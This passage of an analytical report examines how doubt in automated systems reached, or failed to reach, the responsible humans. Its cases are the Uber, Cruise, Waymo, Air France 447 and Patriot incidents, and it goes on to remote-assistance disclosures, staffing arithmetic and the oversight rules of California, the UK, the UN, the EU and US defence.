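| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

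Each time the software changed its label for her, it ignored the record of where she had been. That record would have shown an object moving steadily towards the car's lane, whatever the label. The changing labels were also a sign that the classification was uncertain, but the software had no rule for slowing down in response.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to avoid braking hard for false alarms, and expected the safety driver to deal with real emergencies in the meantime. The car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the delay began, and travelled about 19 metres during it. With the hardest braking the police thought possible there, the car could have stopped in about 21 metres. If it had braked fully at once, it might have stopped just short of her.

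Removing the delay alone would have achieved much less, because Uber also limited how hard the car could brake and how quickly it could increase braking. Without the delay but with those limits, the car would have hit her at about 35 mph instead of 39. When the software calculated that it couldn't avoid a collision within its limits, it was designed to sound an alarm and slow gradually, without braking hard to soften the impact.

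The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The safety driver had been streaming a television show on her phone and was looking down from about 6 seconds until 1 second before impact. She could have seen Herzberg earlier than the car's video suggests. The video shows Herzberg only in the last 2 seconds, but investigators who visited the site at the same time of night could see considerably further. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

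It also blamed Uber for failing to manage a predictable problem. The driver had completed the same loop 73 times in autonomous mode, and she was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving that night. Uber had a camera pointed at her but rarely reviewed such footage. Fortune (2019) reports that less than five months earlier, the company had cut its crews from two people to one.

Uber had arranged for Volvo's own automatic braking to switch off in self-driving mode, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path, assuming perfect sensors. In the simulations, its braking system prevented the collision in 17 cases and reduced the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three.

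After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when it can't avoid a collision. Uber also restored Volvo's warnings and braking, put a second person back in each car and began monitoring drivers' attention as they drove. The company told the NTSB that its new software would have started braking more than 4 seconds before impact. This is plausible given the early detection, though Uber was testing software it had rewritten with this crash in mind.

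### San Francisco, 2023: the pull-over that dragged a woman

On the night of 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise robotaxi set off at a green light in San Francisco, beside a human-driven Nissan. A woman was crossing the far side of the junction against the signal. She walked across the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the robotaxi, which ran over her.

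*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the timeline from two investigations that Cruise commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The robotaxi had tracked the woman for more than 30 seconds. Almost 5 seconds before it hit her, its predictions for her and the Nissan were consistent with the two colliding, but the software didn't account for that possibility.

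After the Nissan hit the pedestrian, the robotaxi's software tracked her only intermittently. She entered the robotaxi's lane 0.78 seconds before impact, when immediate braking would still have avoided her. The software sent the braking command about half a second later, in response to something it had not identified as a person, and the robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph.

At the moment of impact, the software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The car stopped within 2 seconds, and one-twentieth of a second later it began to pull over. Pulling over after a minor side impact would clear the road for other traffic, but the woman was trapped underneath, and the car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. It stopped early only because her body caused a wheel to slip, which the software treated as a fault. Otherwise it might have gone on for up to 100 feet.

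The industry calls the stopped state at the end of such a manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that the term only means a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not necessarily to the lowest possible level. In this case, staying still would have been much safer.

The information needed to make that choice was on board. A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not identify them. A remote assistance team in Arizona connected within 5 seconds of impact and saw what had happened, but the car was already moving. Exponent accepted that an alert human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without investigating.

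Remote staff seem to have known about the dragging almost at once, but Cruise's crisis team had to work it out on its own early the next morning. In the Quinn Emanuel report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, investigators found that over 100 employees knew about the dragging before that day's meetings with officials. Cruise tried to play a video of the whole accident at those meetings but didn't mention the dragging, and poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly.

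California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. In November the company recalled 950 cars to change their software so that the cars would stay still after a collision of this kind. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), the chief executive resigned, nine other executives lost their jobs and Cruise laid off 24% of its staff. Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

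### San Francisco, 2025: too many questions at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. They also sent so many requests for confirmation that a backlog built up, and some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion.

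A backlog can grow quickly even when a team is only slightly understaffed. Suppose the team can answer 20 requests a minute from cars and receives 25. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait seven and a half minutes. If each waiting car blocks a lane, other cars may get stuck behind it and send requests of their own.

The law scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, noted that images from that day showed robotaxis blocking one another in junctions and traffic lanes. He suggested that assistants might need to wait for one car to move before answering another, which is hard to arrange if the system handles each car separately. Before Waymo gave its account, he also speculated that mobile networks had failed, that the cars had rejected the assistants' suggestions, or that Waymo lacked a good way to manage a surge in requests. Waymo's explanation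 fits the last of these.

Smith also questions whether a car that stops in a live lane to wait for help meets the definition of Level 4, which requires the system to reach a safe stop by itself. He thinks Level 3, which requires a person to be ready to take over, might be a better description if a human driver wouldn't pause there.

Each car detected that the scene was unusual and asked a person for help, as a designer would want a single uncertain car to do. But one power cut had created uncertainty at junctions across much of the city at the same time, and the person answering one car's request had little information that didn't apply equally to the next. Sending every car a notice of the outage would have removed some of the uncertainty that prompted the requests.

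During the outage, Waymo paused its service, told cars to pull over and brought them back to depots in waves. It has since begun sending its cars information about regional outages so that they can cross junctions where the traffic lights are out "more decisively", and it plans to revise its emergency procedures and first-responder training. The company had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution early in its deployment. Fewer checks should shorten the queues but also give people fewer chances to catch a wrong decision. Waymo doesn't say how many requests its cars sent, how long the cars waited or how often an assistant's answer changed what a car did, so outsiders can't judge whether the checks were worth keeping.

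### Air France 447, 2009: a crew without a reliable speed

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals had blocked its pitot tubes, the probes that measure airspeed. The readings no longer agreed, so the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls switched to a mode with fewer protections against stalling. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift.

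The captain was resting, and two co-pilots were at the controls. The speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60 within moments. One co-pilot took control and pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, the aircraft left the range of conditions for safe flight less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected. The French investigation agency, BEA, found that the captain returned after about a minute and a half. The last recorded values show the nose still pointing up 16 degrees while the aircraft fell at almost 11,000 feet a minute.

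The crew could see that the speeds disagreed, and airlines have a procedure for that. Pilots hold a known nose angle and engine power, which keep the aircraft at a safe speed even if they can't read it. Neither co-pilot called for the procedure. BEA's *Final Report* (2012) lists their failure to connect the lost airspeed with the procedure among the causes. The co-pilots had no training in flying the aircraft by hand at high altitude.

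The readings agreed again in less than a minute, but by then the pilots faced a stall. *'Faulty data misled pilot' in 2009 Atlantic Air France crash* (Brisson, 2012) quotes the chief investigator, Alain Bouillard, as saying that the two pilots never understood that the aircraft had stalled. A stall warning sounded, at one stage for almost a minute. But the system rejected the sensor readings behind the warning when measured speeds were very low, so the warning stopped while the aircraft was still stalled. Lowering the nose, which was the right response, could then start it again. A pilot who judged his actions by the alarm would have concluded that lowering the nose was a mistake.

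Within weeks of the accident, Air France replaced the type of probe involved. The BEA recommended better training. Flying's *The Final Chapter* reports that the BEA also called for changes to how instruments indicate problems and for a review of the stall warning at very low speeds.

### Patriot, 2003: two friendly aircraft

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

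The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait on 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes how Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on radar) coming straight at the battery. The Patriot crew sent an electronic challenge that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. They received no answer and fired in self-defence.

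The British inquiry concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a loss of power, and that the crew didn't know about it. The battery could send an encrypted challenge but had not loaded the codes for a simpler one that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the US, so it could reach its headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery and had no wider picture of the airspace. The software's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were also very broad, because they covered types from around the world instead of those Iraq was likely to have.

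Failure to answer a challenge is weak evidence of a missile when friendly aircraft vastly outnumber missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, estimated that there were about 4,000 friendly flights for each Iraqi ballistic missile during the campaign. If the same ratio applied here, missiles never answered, and 1% of friendly aircraft failed to answer, silence would reduce the odds against a missile from 4,000:1 to 40:1. If the flight path were also 100 times as likely for a missile as for an aircraft, the probability of a missile would rise to 71%. With broader criteria, the path might be only 10 times as likely for a missile, which would make the probability 20%. A crew who feared for their lives might fire even at 20%, but this crew's screen showed a missile symbol without a probability.

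The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, according to the British inquiry, but less than 10 seconds according to Hawley (2007) in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*. The figures may cover different parts of the engagement. The inquiry thought the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed if the crew had waited. But the Army had trained crews to react quickly and trust the system. US investigators found no negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

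Commanders then kept launchers on standby to allow time for a second look. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who later led a review of the shootings, describes what happened next in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Radar interference produced a track of a ballistic missile that didn't exist. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them. The batteries were in automatic mode, so one fired immediately, and its missile hit the F/A-18.

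Earlier tests had shown that Patriot could misclassify what it tracked, but the crews' training did not cover this. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing, according to which 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had also weakened officers' ability to keep track of aircraft. So operators could in principle overrule the software, but they had little basis for doing so.

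After the second shooting, the Air Force took over the authority to fire. The Army later added more oversight of firing decisions and began training crews to question the system's classifications, though Hawley says the training didn't get much longer. In a 2006 test of new software, conditions like those behind the shootings still occurred too often. Hawley had warned about Patriot's automatic mode in 1992, so he has a stake in this interpretation, but the Defense Science Board also called for more operator control.

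### Where the doubt went

| Case | Sign of doubt | What reached the person responsible | Time to think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe | Changing labels | An alarm 0.2 seconds before impact | More than 5 seconds from first detection |
| Cruise | Lost tracking, then legs on camera | Video, after the car had moved off | As long as necessary, if the car had stayed still |
| Waymo | An unusual junction | A question, often late | Plenty for one car, too little for the whole queue |
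| Air France | Conflicting speeds | The conflict itself, with control of the aircraft | Under a minute to prevent the loss of control |
| Tornado | No reply to the challenge | A missile symbol | About a minute, or under 10 seconds |
| F/A-18 | Commanders' distrust of automatic firing | A false missile track | None after the order to "ready" |

In Tempe and with the Tornado, software assigned a definite label to doubtful evidence, and people or other parts of the software then acted on that label. The Air France crew, by contrast, had to resolve the uncertainty themselves while flying the aircraft by hand, and nothing on their displays showed which procedure to use. Only Waymo's cars sent uncertain cases to people as questions they could answer, and the difficulty there was the number of questions.

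The time available also depended on the system's default response. If the car had slowed when its software kept reclassifying Herzberg, both the software and the driver would have had more time. The Air France crew could have gained several minutes by holding the right nose angle and power. They needed that trained response first to keep the aircraft flying, and deliberation would have been useful afterward.

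No single default suits every case. The Cruise car should have stayed where it was, but Waymo's cars caused trouble by staying put. Holding fire would have saved the Tornado, but if the track had been a real missile, it could have killed the battery crew. A designer therefore has to consider what waiting would do in each situation, including when many machines wait at once.

### What a single case can establish

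Case reports are useful for showing how accidents happen. The recorded data from Uber's crash showed that the car's sensors had detected the pedestrian, but that the software had discarded her tracking history. Crash statistics might have shown only that the car hit a pedestrian at night, which would suggest that its sensors didn't work in the dark. After reading about this one crash, engineers elsewhere can check whether their own software discards tracking history in the same way.

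One case can't show how often the software misread pedestrians in this way. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. Suppose the error occurred once in every 1,000 trips, and safety drivers took over in time on 49 of those 50 occasions. The one death would get a detailed public report, and the other 49 errors would get, at best, brief entries in a company log. The fleet's earlier record also gave little warning. In 33 of its 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, another vehicle had hit the Uber car.

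The same problem affects judgements about people. The BEA examined more than a dozen other flights on which airspeed readings had failed at cruising height, and their crews had kept control. Anyone who knew only about Flight 447 would conclude that pilots can't cope with the fault. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft in the 1991 Gulf War, but the Army left that war more confident in Patriot than before.

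Even when somebody has counted the events, the rate depends on what you divide them by. Two of the 11 US Patriot engagements in 2003 hit friendly aircraft. That rate, 18%, matters to an officer deciding whether to trust a missile warning, though with so few engagements the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 52%. For a pilot deciding whether to fly, the relevant rate is two in 41,000 coalition flights, or about 1 in 20,000.

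Investigators also judge decisions already knowing the outcome. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer in the F/A-18 case because it thought he had enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley calls this hindsight bias, since the crew had followed their training and thought their target was a missile. Volvo's simulation and the NTSB's visit to the Tempe road are useful because they test what a system or person could have done, instead of relying on how obvious the danger seems afterwards.

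Who investigates also matters. Waymo wrote its own account. Cruise hired both firms that examined its accident, Quinn Emanuel and Exponent. Smith (2024) observes that Quinn Emanuel, whose clients included General Motors, quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of General Motors'. Exponent's conclusion that a human driver would have stayed put is more persuasive because it went against Cruise's interests.

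Sometimes the evidence is missing or secret. *Time to Reflect* (Rosenkrans, 2012) reports that the Air France investigators did not know for 23 months whether they would ever recover the flight data from the seabed. The full Defense Science Board report on Patriot is classified, and according to its public summary, there was often too little data to establish exactly what had failed.

A company that learns from an accident how its system can fail can then search its logs for the same failure in ordinary operation. It could look for objects whose labels changed repeatedly before they entered the car's path, or for cars that moved off within a second of an impact. The search would include cases where a safety driver braked in time or the object turned out to be a plastic bag.

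## What operators disclose and regulators require

Outsiders can't search a company's logs, so most of what they know about human help comes from the company's answers to official questions. In February 2026 US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies with automated cars or lorries how often remote staff help their vehicles, how quickly those staff respond and what training they get. All seven replied, but none would reveal how often its vehicles need help.

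### What the companies told Markey

At Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, remote staff can advise a vehicle but can't drive it. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, explains that a lorry must stay safe even if nobody answers its request for advice, for example by pulling off the freeway. Letters from May Mobility, Motional, Nuro and Zoox describe much the same arrangement, in which a person suggests an action and the vehicle's software decides whether that action is safe.

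Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistants are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. About half of the assistants work in the Philippines and half in the US, where a specialist team deals with collisions and the police. According to the company's letter, an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average. Waymo also has a tool that lets a person prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, but had never used it outside training.

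These figures put an upper limit on how often staff can help. With 70 people on duty at all times, staff work 11,760 hours a week. The fleet drives about 4 million miles in that time, so each staff hour covers about 340 miles. If every request took 30 seconds and the staff never paused, they could answer one request every 2.8 miles. The real rate must be lower, but Waymo's figures don't show whether it is one request every 5 miles or one every 500.

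Tesla is the only one of the seven companies that lets remote staff drive a car as a last resort. They can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. Tesla says in its letter that this lets staff move a car out of a bad position without waiting for somebody to reach it.

UA.News' *Five Tesla robotaxi crashes recorded during remote control*, which summarises an analysis by Electrek, counts five such collisions among 36 Tesla robotaxi incident reports. In July 2025, a remote operator in Austin drove a car over a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 mph. Remote staff take over when a car is already stuck, often in a tight space, so some bumps are likely. Tesla doesn't publish how many remote drives end safely, so outsiders can't calculate a collision rate.

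### Does the delay matter?

*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, uses letters and later correspondence to compare how long information takes to travel between vehicles and staff.

| Company | Reported one-way delay |
|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 milliseconds, 500 at worst |
| Waymo | 150 milliseconds for US staff, 250 for staff abroad |
| Nuro | 200 milliseconds |
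| Motional | 300 milliseconds from vehicle to person, 80 back |
| Zoox | 333 milliseconds at worst |
| Aurora and Tesla | Not given |

The senator's office sees a safety risk in this range, and cites the 2019 experiment in which a delay of about 300 milliseconds made remote driving worse. But it acknowledges that no research has identified a dangerous delay for remote assistance. The delays for Waymo's American and overseas staff differ by a tenth of a second, which is small compared with the seconds a person needs to look at the scene and answer. Delay matters most for Tesla, because its staff can steer. At 10 mph, a car travels 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds, more than the clearance in many alleys.

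The office also objects that Waymo's overseas assistants need only a Philippine driving licence. Waymo replies that it trains them in local road rules and that they never drive. The objection is stronger when a question they are asked depends on a local rule, such as when to stop for a school bus.

### The missing number

The companies give several reasons for not publishing how often their vehicles need help. May Mobility argues that companies measure this differently, so comparing their figures could be misleading. Waymo calls the number a trade secret that would show competitors how its engineering is progressing. It also says a raw count of requests means little, because its cars sometimes send requests when they could proceed without help, and they resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before a person answers.

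Waymo's point about raw counts is reasonable, but Markey also asked what proportion of sessions led to human input that changed the vehicle's plan. That figure would exclude requests that the car resolved without human input. A shared definition would deal with May Mobility's objection. The commercial objection is harder to assess from outside the companies, though a regulator could collect the figures in confidence.

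Percentages reported without totals can mislead. Motional reports that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by 2026. The number of interactions involving obstacles may have fallen, but it could also have stayed the same while the total grew. For example, 900 such interactions would be 90% of a total of 1,000 but 6% of a total of 15,000.

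Markey's office argues that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims of autonomy. That may be true of the marketing, but a car that often requests help could still be safer than one that proceeds despite uncertainty. A more serious criticism is that the software may not always reject dangerous advice, despite the companies' assurances. The Waymo that passed a school bus in Austin in January 2026 was acting on an assistant's wrong answer. A car can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist there, but it is much less able to reject a wrong answer to a question it could not resolve itself.

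Senator Markey's office found no federal standards for remote assistance. He has called for federal oversight of it, and Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that he urged federal safety officials to investigate.

### When a thousand cars ask at once

A hypothetical request rate shows why the missing number matters. Suppose each request takes 30 seconds of a person's time, so 70 people can handle 140 a minute. If each of 3,000 cars makes a request once every 30 minutes, 100 arrive a minute and the staff are busy 71% of the time.

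This works well if the cars run into trouble independently. The number of requests would exceed 140 in only about one minute every 11 days, and the staff would soon catch up.

If fog or a power cut makes 1,000 of the cars send a request every 5 minutes, they send 200 a minute and the other 2,000 send about 67, for a total of 267. The backlog initially grows by 127 a minute, then more slowly as more cars wait, because a waiting car doesn't send another request until it has an answer. If the affected cars send their next request an average of 5 minutes after their last answer, and the others an average of 30 minutes after theirs, the number waiting levels off at about 940, and each car waits nearly seven minutes. More than a third of those cars are outside the affected area and have to wait because all 3,000 share the same staff.

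Independent requests largely even out across a big fleet, since some cars send more than usual while others send fewer, but a shared cause makes many cars send more at once. If requests were independent, 267 in one minute would be practically impossible, so a manager who planned from ordinary days would never staff for it. Keeping up with that rate would take 134 people, who would be busy only 37% of the time on an ordinary day.

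The existing 70 assistants could also keep up by answering in under 16 seconds instead of 30, but they might make more mistakes. Waymo measures them on both correctness and handling time, so they face the same trade-off between speed and accuracy as the driver deciding how many glances to take.

Zoox monitors how busy its staff are and can bring in more people, move requests to another centre or reduce the number of robotaxis available. Waymo can also add staff and move work between its four centres. Reducing the number of available robotaxis keeps the problem from growing but doesn't help cars already stuck in a queue like the one in the San Francisco outage.

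### What the rules require of people

Current rules give people several different jobs when an automated system is unsure or fails.

| Rule | Who must act | Time the rule sets |
|---|---|---|
| California's deployment rules | A person in the driver's seat, where the system needs one | None in the definition |
| California's emergency rules | Remote staff, when emergency services call | 30 seconds to answer |
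| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The "user-in-charge", when the car demands it | Long enough to take control, with no figure in the Act |
| UN Regulation 157 | The driver, when the car requests it | Normally at least 10 seconds before the car starts to stop by itself |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | People who oversee a high-risk system | None |
| US defence department Directive 3000.09 | Commanders and weapon operators | None |

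### Keeping a car within its limits

The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a manufacturer to identify the conditions in which its car is designed to work, called the operational design domain. The manufacturer must also certify that the car can't drive itself outside those conditions, and submit a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the car is safe.

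Software can easily enforce a boundary on a map. A limit based on fog or roadworks is harder to enforce because the car must first detect them. If it mistakes fog for clear air, it will keep driving outside its operating domain.

UN Regulation 157, which the US doesn't apply, covers cars that drive themselves on motorways and similar roads. The driving system must detect conditions that shorten its sensors' range, such as poor visibility, and compensate, for example by slowing down or returning control to the driver. NHTSA is examining similar abilities in Tesla's driver-assistance system, which is less automated than the systems the UN rule covers.

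Other people can also direct a vehicle out of its design domain. California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) considers a driverless lorry that police direct off a freeway because of an incident. The detour may be outside the lorry's design domain, so the lorry may have to come to a stable stop. The officer then has to deal with a stationary lorry and may need the company to send somebody.

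A regulator can also impose limits that don't depend on the car's judgement. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* lists powers to restrict the size of a company's fleet and where, how fast and in what weather its cars drive. In November 2026 the department barred Waymo from the state's freeways after several cars entered active construction zones. The department called this an "imminent hazard", according to Asianet Newsable's *Zero To Sixty*.

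Digital Journal's *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban* (2026) reports that Waymo then temporarily withdrew from freeways across the US. The company also filed two recalls, covering closed freeway lanes and junctions where people direct traffic. Cars kept off freeways can't make this error there, even if they still can't recognise roadworks, but the ban came only after several incidents.

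The department can also revoke a permit if a car poses an "unreasonable risk". Inside Global Tech points out that the regulations don't define this term. Leaving it undefined lets officials respond to unexpected failures, but gives companies little idea of how many errors are too many.

### Ten seconds to take over

Some automated cars still need a person ready to drive. California calls this person a "fallback-ready user", who must be in the driver's seat, able to drive, and receptive to requests to intervene and to evident system failures. Requiring users to be receptive to failures assumes that they can detect them, but a car that has misclassified a pedestrian may feel and sound normal.

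Under the UK Act, a car doesn't count as travelling autonomously if somebody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately if needed, so a system that relies on a driver to catch its errors can't qualify as self-driving. While an authorised feature is driving, the user-in-charge is immune from most offences arising from how the car drives. If the car demands that she take over, it must keep driving safely during a transition period and deal safely with the situation if she doesn't respond. The Act leaves the length of that period to later requirements. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

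UN Regulation 157 lets a car start its own stopping manoeuvre if the driver doesn't respond to a takeover request, but no sooner than 10 seconds after the request unless the car has a severe failure. Going by the takeover experiments described earlier, ten seconds is roughly enough for a typical driver to find out where the other cars are, though her sense of their speeds would still be improving.

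At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation allows, the car travels 361 metres in those 10 seconds. It has to drive itself over that distance, in whatever conditions triggered the takeover request. This arrangement suits a motorway exit that can be anticipated. If a stopped lorry appears 100 metres ahead, the car has to make the emergency manoeuvre itself, and the regulation requires it to be able to.

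The car must also check that the driver is available, from signs such as blinking, head movements and use of the controls. These checks can detect a driver who has fallen asleep, but they can't show whether an awake driver understands the traffic or will act in time, as the test-track crashes described earlier showed.

A broader draft UN regulation, with a vote planned for June 2026, also covers vehicles with no driver. It relies more on safety cases and audits than on fixed times.

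### Duties on remote staff

California's 2026 rules set qualifications and training for remote drivers and assistants. Since 1 July 2026, companies with driverless cars have also had to answer a dedicated emergency line within 30 seconds. They must direct their cars to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of an official message, and give each car a voice link so emergency crews beside it can talk to a person.

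These duties place separate demands on staff during a citywide problem, when emergency crews are likely to call while the cars are also sending requests. In the invented example, a call that joined the ordinary queue would wait more than six minutes, so a company would need to give emergency calls priority or keep separate staff for them. Even a person who answers within 30 seconds may not yet know anything about the car or the scene.

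In September 2026 California adopted Senate Bill 1246, most of which takes effect on 1 July 2028. Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026) lists its main duties:

- Remote drivers must be in the US and hold a licence valid in California.
- Companies must immediately send a technician when a car is immobilised or blocks traffic.
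- During a fleetwide failure, they must tell local authorities where their cars are and what condition they are in.
- They must keep enough communications capacity for the maximum number of remote sessions that can happen at once.

The last duty concerns capacity for communication, which isn't the same as having enough people to answer. If 70 assistants can each handle one session, a company might argue that the maximum is 70 and that it already complies, even with 900 cars waiting. Senator Cortese's office promised in *No Driver, No Oversight?* that the bill would "end the practice of one person monitoring dozens of vehicles". Legal 500's summary of the final law mentions no limit on the number of vehicles per person.

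Supporters and critics disagree about whether the law was needed. Writing on behalf of the state's cities, Conklin (2026) argued in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* that emergency crews could be left to deal with stalled cars because companies had no duty to send anybody. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objects to adding rigid requirements to rules that the motor vehicle department had already revised through three rounds of public comment. The two positions partly concern different things, since a technician can remove a stalled car but can't help a car that needs an answer within seconds.

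The law will produce some useful data. Companies must report technicians' response times, immobilised vehicles and obstructions every quarter, and the department must publish summaries for each company. But the listed records don't include ordinary requests for help, so a wrong answer to such a request might not appear in the published figures unless the car then crashes, stalls or blocks the road.

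Under the UK Act, the licensed operator of a car with no user-in-charge has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during a journey. This could include problems for which the car doesn't request help. An operator that relied only on requests from its cars would need another way to find out when one had made a mistake with high confidence, such as calls from passengers or automatic checks of the car's behaviour.

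### Human oversight in Europe and in war

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice signs of malfunction, override its output, stop it safely, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law moved the start dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date covers uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, including AI safety components for managing road traffic. The later one covers AI in certain regulated products. Article 14 doesn't directly require a robotaxi to have a human supervisor, because cars fall mainly under separate EU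 vehicle rules. The EU must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes those rules.

The article sets no minimum time for a decision. A traffic controller may have a real chance to override a proposed closure after studying it for ten minutes, but may be able to do little more than press a stop button if given three seconds. Awareness of automation bias may not help much, since the drivers who crashed on the test track had heard about their system's limits beforehand. Designers could do more by testing whether supervisors detect realistic errors in the time available, and changing the system if they don't.

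US defence policy on autonomous weapons, set out in Directive 3000.09 and revised in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve every shot, and it doesn't define how much judgement is appropriate. If a weapon can't complete an attack within the limits its operators intended, it must stop or get further input from them. The directive also requires realistic testing, training, and controls that trained operators can readily understand.

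The requirements on testing and information would have mattered most for the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. Asking the crew to confirm the attack in the short time they had would have added little, because they saw nothing on their screen that gave them a reason to refuse. The directive also exempts some operator-supervised defences against sudden or massed attacks from the senior review that other autonomous weapons need, although the operators of these defences have the least time to think.
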